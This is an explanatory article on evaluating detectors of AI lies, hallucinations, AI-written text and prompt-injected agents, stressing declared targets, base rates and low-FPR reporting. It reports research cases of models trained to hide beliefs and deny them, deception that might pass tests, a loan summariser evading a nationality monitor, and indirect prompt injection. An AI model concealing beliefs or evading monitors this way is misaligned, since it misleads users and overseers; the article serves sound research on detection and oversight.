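# What Counts as a Trustworthy Detector: Targets, Tests, Released Evidence and Stated Limits

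## What is a detector, and what does it mean to say that one works?

A detector is a method that takes an input and returns a score or a yes-or-no answer indicating whether a stated property is present. In work on AI, the input is usually something an AI system has written or done, and the property is something people want to know about but cannot easily see for themselves, such as whether a chatbot lied or invented a legal citation, whether a machine wrote a student's essay, or whether an attacker has taken control of a software agent.

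### Four kinds of detector

A lie detector for language models (the systems behind chatbots) classifies a statement as a lie or not a lie for the model in question, which is roughly how *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) defines it. The classification depends on the model because a lie is usually defined as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a model that is merely wrong is not lying. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to treat its user as a woman and to hide this. When a user asks, "Do you believe that I am male or female?", the model first writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing so. It then answers that it has no information about the user's gender. One of the study's detectors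 takes this transcript as input and outputs a grade from 0 to 10 for its confidence that the model lied.

A hallucination detector looks for content that a model has made up, whether or not anything like lying is going on. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built one that runs while the model is still writing. One input is a long legal answer that mentions a "Jonathan M. Madero" and a "BlackBerry Curve 8330". The detector gives every token (a word or a piece of one) a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that the token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. Other hallucination detectors give the whole answer a single label, 0 for truthful or 1 for hallucinated.

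The detectors most people have encountered are those for AI-written text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) starts with an instructor who pastes in an essay and a few seconds later reads "98% AI-generated". Commercial detectors differ in what they return. GPTZero labels a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and adds a low, medium or high confidence (*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, 2026). Pangram divides the text into segments, gives each a probability, and then produces one label for the whole text (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025).

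A detector of hijacked agents deals with actions. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a mail client, a payment service or a web browser. The model receives each tool's result as text, and an attacker who can plant instructions in that text can sometimes redirect the agent. This is called indirect prompt injection. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls and give the whole session a score. Other detectors screen each tool result before the agent reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gives an example from a banking task in which the user wants to update a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns the message "Password updated.", and a detector called PIGuard gives that message the highest possible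 score, 1.00, even though nothing malicious has happened.

### How people build them

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, sorts them by how much access to the model they need. The same sorting works well enough for lie detectors.

A probe needs the most. While a language model processes text it computes, for each token and at each of its layers, a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers. The simplest version multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

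p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, w and b are what the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. The hallucination probe's labels came from a second language model, which searched the web for each name and date. The best-known lie probe comes from Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) and uses logistic regression, a standard method for fitting such weights. The version that Cooney and colleagues ran was trained on factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or to deceive, and it scores an answer by averaging over its tokens.

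A classifier on output probabilities needs less access to the model. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and some providers expose these probabilities. Cooney and colleagues tested a design introduced by Pacchiardi and colleagues in 2023. After the suspect answer, the tester asks the model 50 unrelated yes/no questions and, for each, records the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A logistic classifier turns the 50 numbers into one score. This can work only if having just lied shifts the later answers consistently, which is not obvious in advance.

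The third approach, a judge model, needs only text. It is a language model that is given a transcript and told to decide whether the property is present. The 0-to-10 grade in the example above came from a judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which saw the other model's reasoning and answer. The researchers removed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts) from the transcript because it might have contained an order to lie.

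A judge can fail because the transcript may hold no evidence. FAR.AI's deception team illustrate this with a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to show some behaviour so that they can test detectors on it. Theirs used the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and denied having any such goal. In a subtler case, *Telling FIBS* (2026) put an exam question to a model ten times, kept the question only if all ten answers agreed, and then added a hint that pushed the model towards a different answer. Nobody can tell from the resulting transcript alone whether the model believes what it wrote, but a probe might, because it reads the activations.

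However, a probe can track the wrong feature of the activations, as the FAR.AI team (who favour probes) concede, and using one requires access to the model's internals. When Cooney and colleagues tested their detectors on models trained to lie, the judge did best, partly because of how they had checked that the models were lying. They looked for the hidden belief in the model's written reasoning, which the judge could also read, and discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it.

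### From score to verdict

Nearly all of these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose a threshold at or above which the detector raises a flag. Cooney and colleagues set the judge's threshold at 8 by rule of thumb. For the probes and the probability classifier, they set it at the score that only 1% of answers to a set of ordinary requests would reach.

Suppose a judge with a threshold of 8 grades 100 lies and 100 honest answers. These counts are made up.

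| | Flagged (8 or more) | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Most of the standard measures come straight out of this table.

- The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of lies that the detector flags: 80/100 = 0.80.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest answers that it flags: 10/100 = 0.10.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 80/90, or about 0.89.
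- Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which is the share of honest answers that the detector leaves alone: (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85. Coin-tossing gets 0.5.

Precision, unlike the other measures, uses counts from both rows of the table, so it would fall if lies were rarer than honest answers.

Some projects combine these measures into a single grade. For example, garak is a tool that scans language models for failures, and its documentation page *Detector Quality Metrics* ranks detectors by F1, a kind of average of precision and recall. The judge in the table has an F1 of about 0.84, which garak's scale rates "Excellent", even though the judge wrongly flags one in ten honest answers.

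If we raise the threshold to 9 and keep the judge's grades the same, it might flag 60 of the lies and 2 of the honest answers. The true positive rate would drop to 0.60, the false positive rate to 0.02, and balanced accuracy to 0.79, while precision would rise to 0.97. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed lie and a false accusation each do, which the table does not show.

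AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, with a tie counting as half. With 100 lies and 100 honest answers, there are 10,000 pairs to compare. A value of 1 means that every lie scores higher than every honest answer, and 0.5 is chance. Because AUROC depends on the order of the scores, it can't be computed from the table above, which doesn't include them. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has decided how to use them, but it doesn't show how well a detector performs at a particular threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by tool-using agents that had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of cases at a false alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at a rate of 1%.

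### What "the detector works" leaves out

Schnell's 98% could be the probability that a machine wrote the essay, the fraction of sentences that look machine-written, or a raw score rescaled to resemble a percentage. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) argue in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* that "The detector returned 0.87" asserts no proposition, so an accused author has nothing to rebut. Makers also differ in what they count as AI-written. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), which compares detectors of AI-written text, does not score Pangram on documents that put human ideas into AI prose, because Pangram and the benchmarks label such documents by different rules. Two detectors can disagree about such a document and each be correct by its own definition.

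A claim that a detector works should say what it detects and on which inputs, because the same detector can catch most prompt injections in one collection and very few in another. Liu set PIGuard's threshold to allow 1% false alarms on each of two collections of injected text. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo, where the text is what an agent's tools return.

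Choosing which of a detector's labels to count as AI sets a threshold, even if it doesn't look like one. In the study of admissions essays, GPTZero rarely labeled human work "AI". Counting "Mixed" as AI too, and accepting low-confidence labels, raised the false positive rate about tenfold. Two colleges using the same software are therefore running different detectors if one treats "Mixed" as proof of AI use and the other ignores it.

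How much harm an error does depends on how the detector is used. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo. If one flagged result is enough to stop a task, it would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks in which nothing was wrong. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia think a loosely calibrated screen may be acceptable if a flag only means that a person reads a paper sooner, but they want a stated error rate if a flag can get the paper rejected. This seems right, and it implies that the same test results can be good enough for one use but not for another.

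A complete claim about the judge in the table, one that someone could check, would be that the judge flags 80% of lies and 10% of honest answers when model M is asked direct questions about itself and the threshold is 8, and that its makers propose it for choosing which transcripts a person reads first. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) asks for similar details from anyone who advertises "99% accurate deepfake detection", including which generators made the fakes and what share of the test items were fake.

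### Four requirements

Detector makers have no single accepted standard for what they must show. Several groups have published partly overlapping proposals, and four requirements drawn from these cover the gaps above.

A detector's maker should declare its target: the property the detector is supposed to find, and the inputs and setting for which the claim holds. This requirement has the broadest backing. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (FAR.AI staff, 2026) reports that roughly 25 researchers tried to agree on principles for evaluating deception detectors. Their list of five "must-haves" includes naming the target and naming the tested inputs.

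Next is a minimum evaluation suite, the smallest set of tests needed to support the claim. The idea is also used outside AI. *SoK* (2026), a review of software that detects web trackers, lists questions for a "minimum-viable assessment of a detector's performance". Abbasi and colleagues have their own list for hijacked agents. Any such suite needs test cases with correct labels, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field does not yet have them for deception.

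A result is reconstructable if an outsider can recompute it from what the detector's makers released. None of the workshop's five must-haves includes this, and the case for it comes mostly from people who tried to recompute results. Apollo Research's probe had a reported true positive rate of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues reran the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, which they probably would have missed without access to the code. After they corrected it, the true positive rate was 73.2%.

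The last requirement is a statement of where not to trust the detector. The workshop's version is to document what changes in the world would make the method stop working. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would build part of this into the output, so that a detector can return "insufficient evidence" instead of a score when a text is short and there is no record of how its author wrote it.

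## Why can one good score mislead?

Many papers on detectors lead with one figure, often an AUROC. That figure can be correct and still mislead readers about how the detector will perform in use. The property the detector looks for may be rare, or the figure may average over thresholds that nobody would choose. The scores may be in the right order but on the wrong side of the threshold. A mean over several test sets may also hide a failure on one of them.

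### When the target is rare

Precision depends on the base rate, which is how common the property is among the cases the detector sees. Take N cases. N × base rate of them have the property, and the detector flags a share of these equal to its true positive rate. The other N × (1 − base rate) don't have it, and the detector flags a share of these equal to its false positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags makes N cancel:

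precision = (base rate × TPR) / (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

Dividing the correct flags by the false ones instead gives a version that is easier to use in one's head:

correct flags / false flags = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [TPR / FPR]

TPR / FPR comes from the detector's test results. The other factor depends on where someone uses the detector, and a better detector doesn't change it.

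Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia consider an academic venue that receives 20,000 submissions and runs a detector with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.01, which they call strong by current benchmark standards. The table gives their counts and the precision calculated from them.

| Share of authors who broke the rule | FPR | Violators flagged | Compliant authors flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01 | 800 of 1,000 | 190 of 19,000 | 0.81 |
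| 1% | 0.01 | 160 of 200 | 198 of 19,800 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 160 of 200 | 990 of 19,800 | 0.14 |

The detector is the same in the first two rows, but its flags go from mostly right to mostly wrong. The last row somewhat understates precision, because a looser threshold would normally catch more violators as well. But even if it caught all 200, precision would be only 0.17. If one author in 1,000 broke the rule, TPR / FPR would have to exceed 999 before a flag was more likely right than wrong. With a TPR of 0.80, the FPR would have to be below about 0.0008, and measuring a rate that low takes thousands of human-written papers.

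This is an old problem in lie detection. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a hypothetical example of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, screened by a polygraph with an "accuracy index" of 0.90. The index is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). A threshold that catches 8 of the spies also fails 1,598 loyal employees. A threshold that fails only 39 loyal employees lets 8 of the 10 spies pass. The council thought 0.90 was more than a polygraph would achieve in the field.

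The National Research Council also applied the same imaginary test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Depending on the threshold, between 83% and 98% of the suspects who failed would be guilty, compared with at most 5% of the employees who failed. Across the values it tried, the council found that the base rate mattered far more than the threshold or the accuracy of the test. These numbers rest on a simple model of how scores are distributed, and the council warned against taking them literally, though it expected the orders of magnitude to hold.

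Nobody knows the base rate of hijacked agents. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks or anomalies in agents' records. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied its share. Successful hijacks are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, so Abbasi and colleagues calculated precision for shares between 1% and 10%.

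One of their detectors is a logistic regression on counts of the tools an agent called and ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as session length. Its AUROC is 0.879. They set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test pool, where about half of the sessions were attacks, roughly 80% of its alerts would be correct. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, or about 12 false alerts for each real one.

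That 0.076 also depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions, but 38.7% of the "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. With only ordinary sessions as negatives, precision at a 2% attack rate would be 0.117, and with only hard ones it would be 0.039. So precision at a 2% attack rate has no single value unless the makers also say what the other 98% of sessions are like. The formula lets anyone plug in a new base rate, but it assumes that the TPR and FPR carry over to the new setting, where the harmless sessions may differ.

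### Thresholds that nobody would choose

AUROC has a second definition, equivalent to the one about random pairs, that makes its weakness easier to see. Pick an honest answer at random and put the threshold at its score. The chance that a random lie scores higher is then the TPR at that threshold. Because we picked the honest answer at random, every false positive rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. AUROC is therefore the average TPR over all false positive rates:

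AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(f) df

where f is the false positive rate. An FPR of 60% counts as much in this average as an FPR of 1%, although hardly anyone would run a detector that flags 60% of innocent cases. The range from 0 to 2%, where many users would want to be, contributes one fiftieth of the total. A detector that caught nothing until its FPR reached 2%, and everything after that, would have an AUROC of 0.98.

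The probe in *AgentDecept*, with an AUROC of 0.979, comes close to this. It looks for falsification, meaning explicit false claims that the record of the agent's actions contradicts. The test had 37 runs with falsification and 295 without. The probe caught 7 of the 37 (18.9%) at a 1% FPR, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. A second version, which also looked for concealment and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% at a 2% FPR.

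With only 37 positive runs, each one moves the TPR by almost three percentage points, so these figures are rough. *AgentDecept* measures the TPR per run but the FPR per turn, and its runs average 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 2% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 28% of honest 16-turn runs. Turns in the same run are probably alike, which would lower that number, but the 2% figure still understates how often an honest run triggers a false alarm.

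The same pattern appears outside this one small test. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) examined monitors that read agents' activations, using thresholds certified to keep the FPR within 5%. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% of positive cases, and one with an AUROC of 0.935 caught 72%. Both fell short of the 80% minimum set in advance. They did beat baselines that had no access to activations, so reading the activations helped.

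Two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can also catch very different shares of machine-written text at a low FPR. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained RoBERTa, a standard text classifier, on several collections of human and machine writing and tested each trained version on the other collections. One version, tested on peer reviews, had an AUROC of 0.931 and caught 52.9% of machine-written reviews at a 1% FPR. Another, tested on academic writing, had an AUROC of 0.920 and caught 4.2% at the same FPR.

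If the scores of human and machine texts formed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.920 would correspond to a TPR of about 37% at an FPR of 1%. The real scores evidently don't follow that pattern. A few human texts with very high scores would be enough to explain the lower TPR, because the threshold has to sit above all but 1% of the human texts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) makes the same bell-curve comparison for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety rules. For several families of attack, the detection rate was again well below what the AUROC would suggest.

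### Good order, bad threshold

Halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged because the order stays the same, but a fixed threshold will flag fewer cases, possibly none. A detector can therefore rank almost every lie above almost every honest answer and still produce useless classifications at that threshold.

Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest held in July 2026, shows this because each entry had to give both a score and a yes-or-no decision for every transcript. EleutherAI, an AI research group that competed, published results for the organisers' baseline detectors. On Iris, one of the two validation sets, one baseline probe with the model Qwen 3.5 had an AUROC of 0.950 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.635. Another had an AUROC of 0.854 and a balanced accuracy of 0.500, which is what a detector gets by flagging everything or nothing.

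A bad threshold is easier to fix than a bad ranking, at least if someone has labelled examples from the new setting. Operators often lack these examples, and keeping the old threshold can lead to more false alarms or more missed attacks. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector that reads each step of an agent's session as text, leaving out one domain at a time (banking, email and so on), and tested it on the omitted domain. AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959, but at the old threshold the FPR rose from 0.001 to between 0.046 and 0.106 in three domains. In banking and email, the detector instead missed more attacks, catching 34.5% and 62.0% of them, compared with 79.6% before the change of domain.

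They also tried resetting thresholds without labels. For the logistic regression described earlier, they took 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain and moved the threshold until the detector raised alerts at its old rate. Its average FPR fell from 0.50–0.72 to 0.22–0.31, still above its original 0.19.

This failure is worse when the score looks like a probability. A score of 0.95 is supposed to mean that a machine almost certainly wrote the text, and a teacher who reads it that way has no way to know that human-written texts can score as high. Shen and colleagues trained a detector on nine kinds of writing and tested it on a tenth, repeating this until each of the ten had been left out once. Mean AUROC was 0.934, but 3,019 of the 5,000 human-written texts in the tests (60.4%) scored at least 0.95. The AUROC stayed high because machine-written texts tended to score higher still.

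### What an average covers up

The strongest baseline in Aletheia's Quest was a judge model. The organisers ran it on both validation sets, Iris and Notus, with three model families as suspects. The results in the table are from EleutherAI, except for the last column, which adds the mean of each row.

| Judge model baseline | Nemotron | Qwen | Gemma | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, AUROC | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.961 |
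| Iris, balanced accuracy | 0.833 | 0.828 | 0.802 | 0.821 |
| Notus, AUROC | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 | 0.556 |
| Notus, balanced accuracy | 0.560 | 0.512 | 0.552 | 0.541 |

The judge was excellent on Iris and close to chance on Notus, so the average of its six AUROCs, 0.758, wrongly suggests a detector that is mediocre throughout. Someone who had seen only Iris would have thought the problem nearly solved. The contestants didn't know what was in either set, so we can't tell from the results which kinds of lie the judge missed. A detector could do well on Notus, since EleutherAI's own method, which also used a judge model, averaged about 0.885 on it. EleutherAI had a stake in how people see the contest, but its complaint that Iris was too easy is hard to dispute when a baseline scored 0.961.

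An average can also make a detector look merely weak when its scores are reversed in some tests. One baseline probe had an AUROC of 0.854 on Iris with Qwen but 0.338 on Iris with Gemma, which means that honest answers usually scored higher than lies with Gemma. The probe's mean AUROC over all six combinations was 0.565.

In tests by Shen and colleagues, the detector had a mean AUROC of 0.934 across ten kinds of writing, but its performance varied widely among them. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 86.6% of machine-written posts from an argument forum and 27.4% of machine-written news articles.

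Differences between test sets can also be noise, however. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four hallucination detectors on two small language models. The detector that came last with one model, with an AUROC of 0.691, came first with the other, at 0.892. But the models answered so few questions correctly that each AUROC was based on only 5 to 12 correct answers, and the 95% intervals were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. The change in order could easily be noise, and readers would need the intervals to see that.

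Abbasi and colleagues found a clearer reversal when they compared three detectors as more of an agent's tools became unfamiliar. The first used only behavioural features, the second was the logistic regression that adds tool counts, and the third was a small neural network that used the sequence of tool calls. When every tool had appeared in training, the network scored highest at 0.936, followed by the regression at 0.879 and the behavioural detector at 0.830. When the researchers hid the names of all the tools, the order reversed. The behavioural detector stayed at 0.830, while the regression fell to 0.787 and the network to 0.674. The order switched when about half of the tool calls involved known tools.

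Most of this happens because the network never learned what to do with the special token it uses for any unknown tool, as its training data contained no unknown tools. When the researchers randomly replaced a fifth of the tools in training with this token, the network scored 0.943 when the tools were familiar and 0.794 when none were. The fix is easy, but a test set made up entirely of familiar tools would not have shown that it was needed. The reversal may also be less general than it looks, because part of it did not consistently reappear on recorded runs from AgentDojo, the other benchmark in the study.

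Changing the benchmark lowered scores more. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, and tested them on AgentDojo. All five scored between 0.473 and 0.520, so none ranked the sessions better than chance. One had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, and the same design reached 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo. Both benchmarks contain surface cues that reveal attacks, which probably explains much of the gap between these scores.

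AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, did much better. It had no training on either benchmark and reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo when it ran on an open model. But its built-in decision rule flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions, so its precision would be only 0.096 if 2% of sessions were attacks. With a commercial model, that precision would be 0.320 on AgentDojo but only 0.054 on AgentDrift. A detector can therefore score well on a benchmark it wasn't trained on and still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare.

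### What AUROC is good for, and what belongs beside it

AUROC is still a useful measure. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which tests probes for mistaken tool calls, uses it because it doesn't change with the share of errors in the data. This matters when comparing probes on different language models, because some models make more mistakes than others, and precision would be higher on those models even if the probe were no better.

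*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) adds that plain accuracy can mislead when correct and hallucinated answers are very unequal in number. One of the models in *Does the Ranking Hold?* answered only 2.5% of its questions correctly, so a detector that labeled every answer a hallucination would be 97.5% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5.

AUROC also suits early research, when there may be no user to decide how much worse a false accusation is than a missed lie, or the reverse. If AUROC is near 0.5 on a large enough test, the method probably isn't worth pursuing in that form. If AUROC is high but balanced accuracy is poor, moving the threshold may be enough to fix the problem. Aletheia's Quest switched its ranking from balanced accuracy to AUROC after three weeks. That is defensible for a contest about finding signals, but less so if anyone wants to use the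 winning method without changes.

AUROC is useful for comparing methods because it leaves out the base rate and the threshold, but anyone who has to act on a flag needs both. AUROC should therefore be reported with the TPR at a low FPR that the detector's makers chose in advance. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, uses the TPR at a 1% FPR as its main metric and AUROC as a secondary one, on the grounds that false accusations of AI authorship do harm.

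A detector's makers should set the threshold without looking at the test data, then report the false positive rate they actually got. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, one threshold aimed at a 10% false positive rate caught 81% of cases, which would have met the 80% requirement, but the actual false positive rate was 11.4%. The makers should also state whether their rates are per turn, per answer or per session.

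Abbasi and colleagues would also report precision at several stated attack rates, with intervals, and the false positive rate for each kind of harmless case. Any mean should appear with the results for each test set. A fair summary of their logistic regression might read as follows. The AUROC is 0.879 on sessions with familiar tools. At a threshold fixed on training data, the detector catches 77% of attacks and flags 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of hard ones. If 2% of sessions are attacks and the mix of ordinary and hard harmless sessions matches the test, an analyst will get about 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, of which about 15 will be real. If all the tools are new, the overall false positive rate rises from 19% to 66%. This summary is longer than a single score, but a security team could use it to decide whether it has enough analysts.

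## What must a detector say it detects?

Words like "lie", "hallucination" and "AI-written" are too loose to serve as a declared target, because researchers use each of them for several different things. A complete declaration has five parts:

- the property, meaning what has to be true of a case for a flag to be correct
- the unit that gets a verdict, such as a token, a sentence, an answer or a whole conversation
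- the inputs, meaning the kind of material and how much of it the detector sees (an answer with or without the model's reasoning, for example)
- the model observed, which for a probe is the model whose activations it reads, and for a detector of AI-written text is the list of models whose writing it should recognise
- the exclusions, meaning cases that resemble the target but don't count, such as fiction for a lie detector

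The unit of detection is easy to overlook. Suppose a model gives ten answers in a conversation and lies in one of them, and a detector flags all ten. The detector is right if the unit is the conversation, but it has one true positive and nine false positives if the unit is the answer.

### What counts as a lie?

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a chatbot that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The first three rows of the table list their possible explanations. The fourth row is an added case in which the chatbot truthfully describes two small trials that favoured the supplement but leaves out a large one that didn't.

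| Why the chatbot misleads the user | False statement? | Statement the model believes false? | Strategic deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no good information and produces something plausible | Yes | No | No |
| It has seen the negative evidence, but training rewarded agreeing with users | Yes | Probably | No |
| It has a goal, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves | Yes | Probably | Yes |
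| It has the same goal but mentions only the favourable trials | No | No | Yes |

The last column uses Smith and colleagues' definition of strategic deception as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to achieve some outcome. Shi and colleagues define deception by its effect on people's beliefs, whatever the cause, so they would count all four rows as deception if the chatbot behaved that way systematically. A hallucinated citation can therefore be deception under one definition but not the other, and two papers could report very different detection rates for "deception" on the same transcripts.

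Smith and colleagues prefer the narrow target because a model that deceives strategically might behave well whenever someone tests it. Flattery misleads people too, but developers can measure it from a model's answers and probably train it away.

However, the narrow target is hard to apply. Smith and colleagues give the analogy of a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets it into the garden. Habit is more likely if it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical. In one of their AI examples, a model summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. This could be a plan to get past the monitor or an unplanned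 reflex. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a detector of strategic deception should flag it.

A detector's target must also either include or exclude role-play. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty in language models, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice, and assured the President that the documents were secure. MASK's rules would label this dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in this situation and compare such answers to an actor's lines, which the actor doesn't intend the audience to believe.

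An easier target is any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Models presumably produce these much more readily than strategic deception, although researchers would still have to establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues also argue that a detector of known falsehoods would catch strategic deception, since a deceiver must be able to say things it knows to be false. The last row of the table is a counterexample, because the chatbot deceives without saying anything false. Their idea of asking follow-up questions would help, because a chatbot asked whether any large trial found no effect must admit that one did, dodge the question or lie. But the detector would then be finding lies told in answer to follow-up questions, and its makers should state that as the target.

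### How much AI makes a text AI-written?

Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, had 99 people write texts in an editor, mostly with help from a built-in language model. The editor logged every edit and every prompt, so for each of the 362 texts they kept, they knew which words came from the model. This let them label the same texts under different definitions. The basic rule is

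AI share = tokens from the model / all tokens in the span

and the correct label is "AI" if the share is at least τ. Setting τ just above 0 means "any AI text", and setting it at 0.5 means "mostly AI". This τ is part of the definition of a correct answer and is separate from the detector's own threshold. Benchmarks often leave it unstated. Dycke and colleagues found that two of them, DetectRL and Mixset, label every AI-polished document as AI, including some that appear to contain no AI tokens at all.

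They distinguish seven definitions. Three differ in the unit, which can be the document, the sentence, or the passage between one change of author and the next. Two apply a policy to AI-written sentences, based on either what the person asked the model to do or what the sentence contains. The other two depend on whether the words resemble a collection of human writing or the author's own earlier writing, regardless of who produced them.

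Suppose a language model wrote 30% of the words in a research paper, all in response to requests to improve the English, and the author hasn't declared this. The table includes the rules of two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, as Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia describe them.

| Target | Verdict on the paper |
|---|---|
| Any AI text (τ just above 0) | AI |
| Mostly AI text (τ = 0.5) | Human |
| AI sentences that go beyond language polishing | None |
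| AI use that breaks NeurIPS 2026 rules for authors | No violation, because routine language editing needs no mention |
| AI use that breaks ICLR 2026 rules for authors | Violation, because authors must declare any use |

A more accurate detector of AI text wouldn't resolve these differences. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia give the example of two peer reviewers. One writes a full assessment and has a model correct the English, which most conferences allow. The other writes every word of the review personally but pastes the confidential manuscript into a consumer chatbot, which those conferences forbid. A detector of AI text will rate the first reviewer as more suspicious. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose giving the detector the rule, the person's role and task, and any further evidence, such as an edit history. It would then report how well the evidence fits a permitted or a prohibited way of working.

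Dycke and colleagues measured how much the false positive rates of two commercial detectors depend on the definition. The table shows these rates on their texts. The content rule forbids AI sentences that directly answer the prompt or contain a key idea or argument. The intent rule allows AI sentences only if they result from requests to polish the language. A small language model applied both rules, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 70 sentences.

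| Target | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that are at least half AI | 0.115 | 0.155 |
| Sentences that are at least half AI | 0.181 | 0.335 |
| AI sentences that break the content rule | 0.500 | 0.561 |
| AI sentences that break the intent rule | 0.543 | 0.601 |

The rates rise in the last two rows because AI sentences that the rule permits now count as negatives, and the detectors still flag many of them, which they can hardly avoid without access to the prompts. Even in the first row, an accurate label can count as a false positive. If a text is 40% AI and GPTZero correctly labels it "Mixed", the study counts an error because it treats "Mixed" as AI and the text is less than half AI.

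### One name, several signals

A detector may also respond to something narrower than its name suggests. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) examines three statistics that summarise a model's internal state while it processes an answer. Hidden score and matrix entropy are two measures of how spread out the activations are, and attention score measures how much each token attends to itself. The researchers wrote simple questions about multiplication, history and counting, such as "What is 46 × 53?", and damaged the correct answers in five ways. They fed the damaged answers to a small Llama model as though it had written them. The table gives AUROCs for the most severe version of each fault, with the three subjects pooled.

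| Fault in the answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Unneeded hedge ("probably") | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answers a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repeats itself with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Stops early | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

All three are close to chance at detecting wrong numbers, which are probably the errors most people would want a hallucination detector to catch. Hidden score and attention score are good at finding irrelevant answers, but they rate self-contradictory answers as less suspicious than correct ones. Reversing the scores would improve the results in that row but make the others worse. The figures also somewhat overstate performance, because each comes from the model layer that gave the best result.

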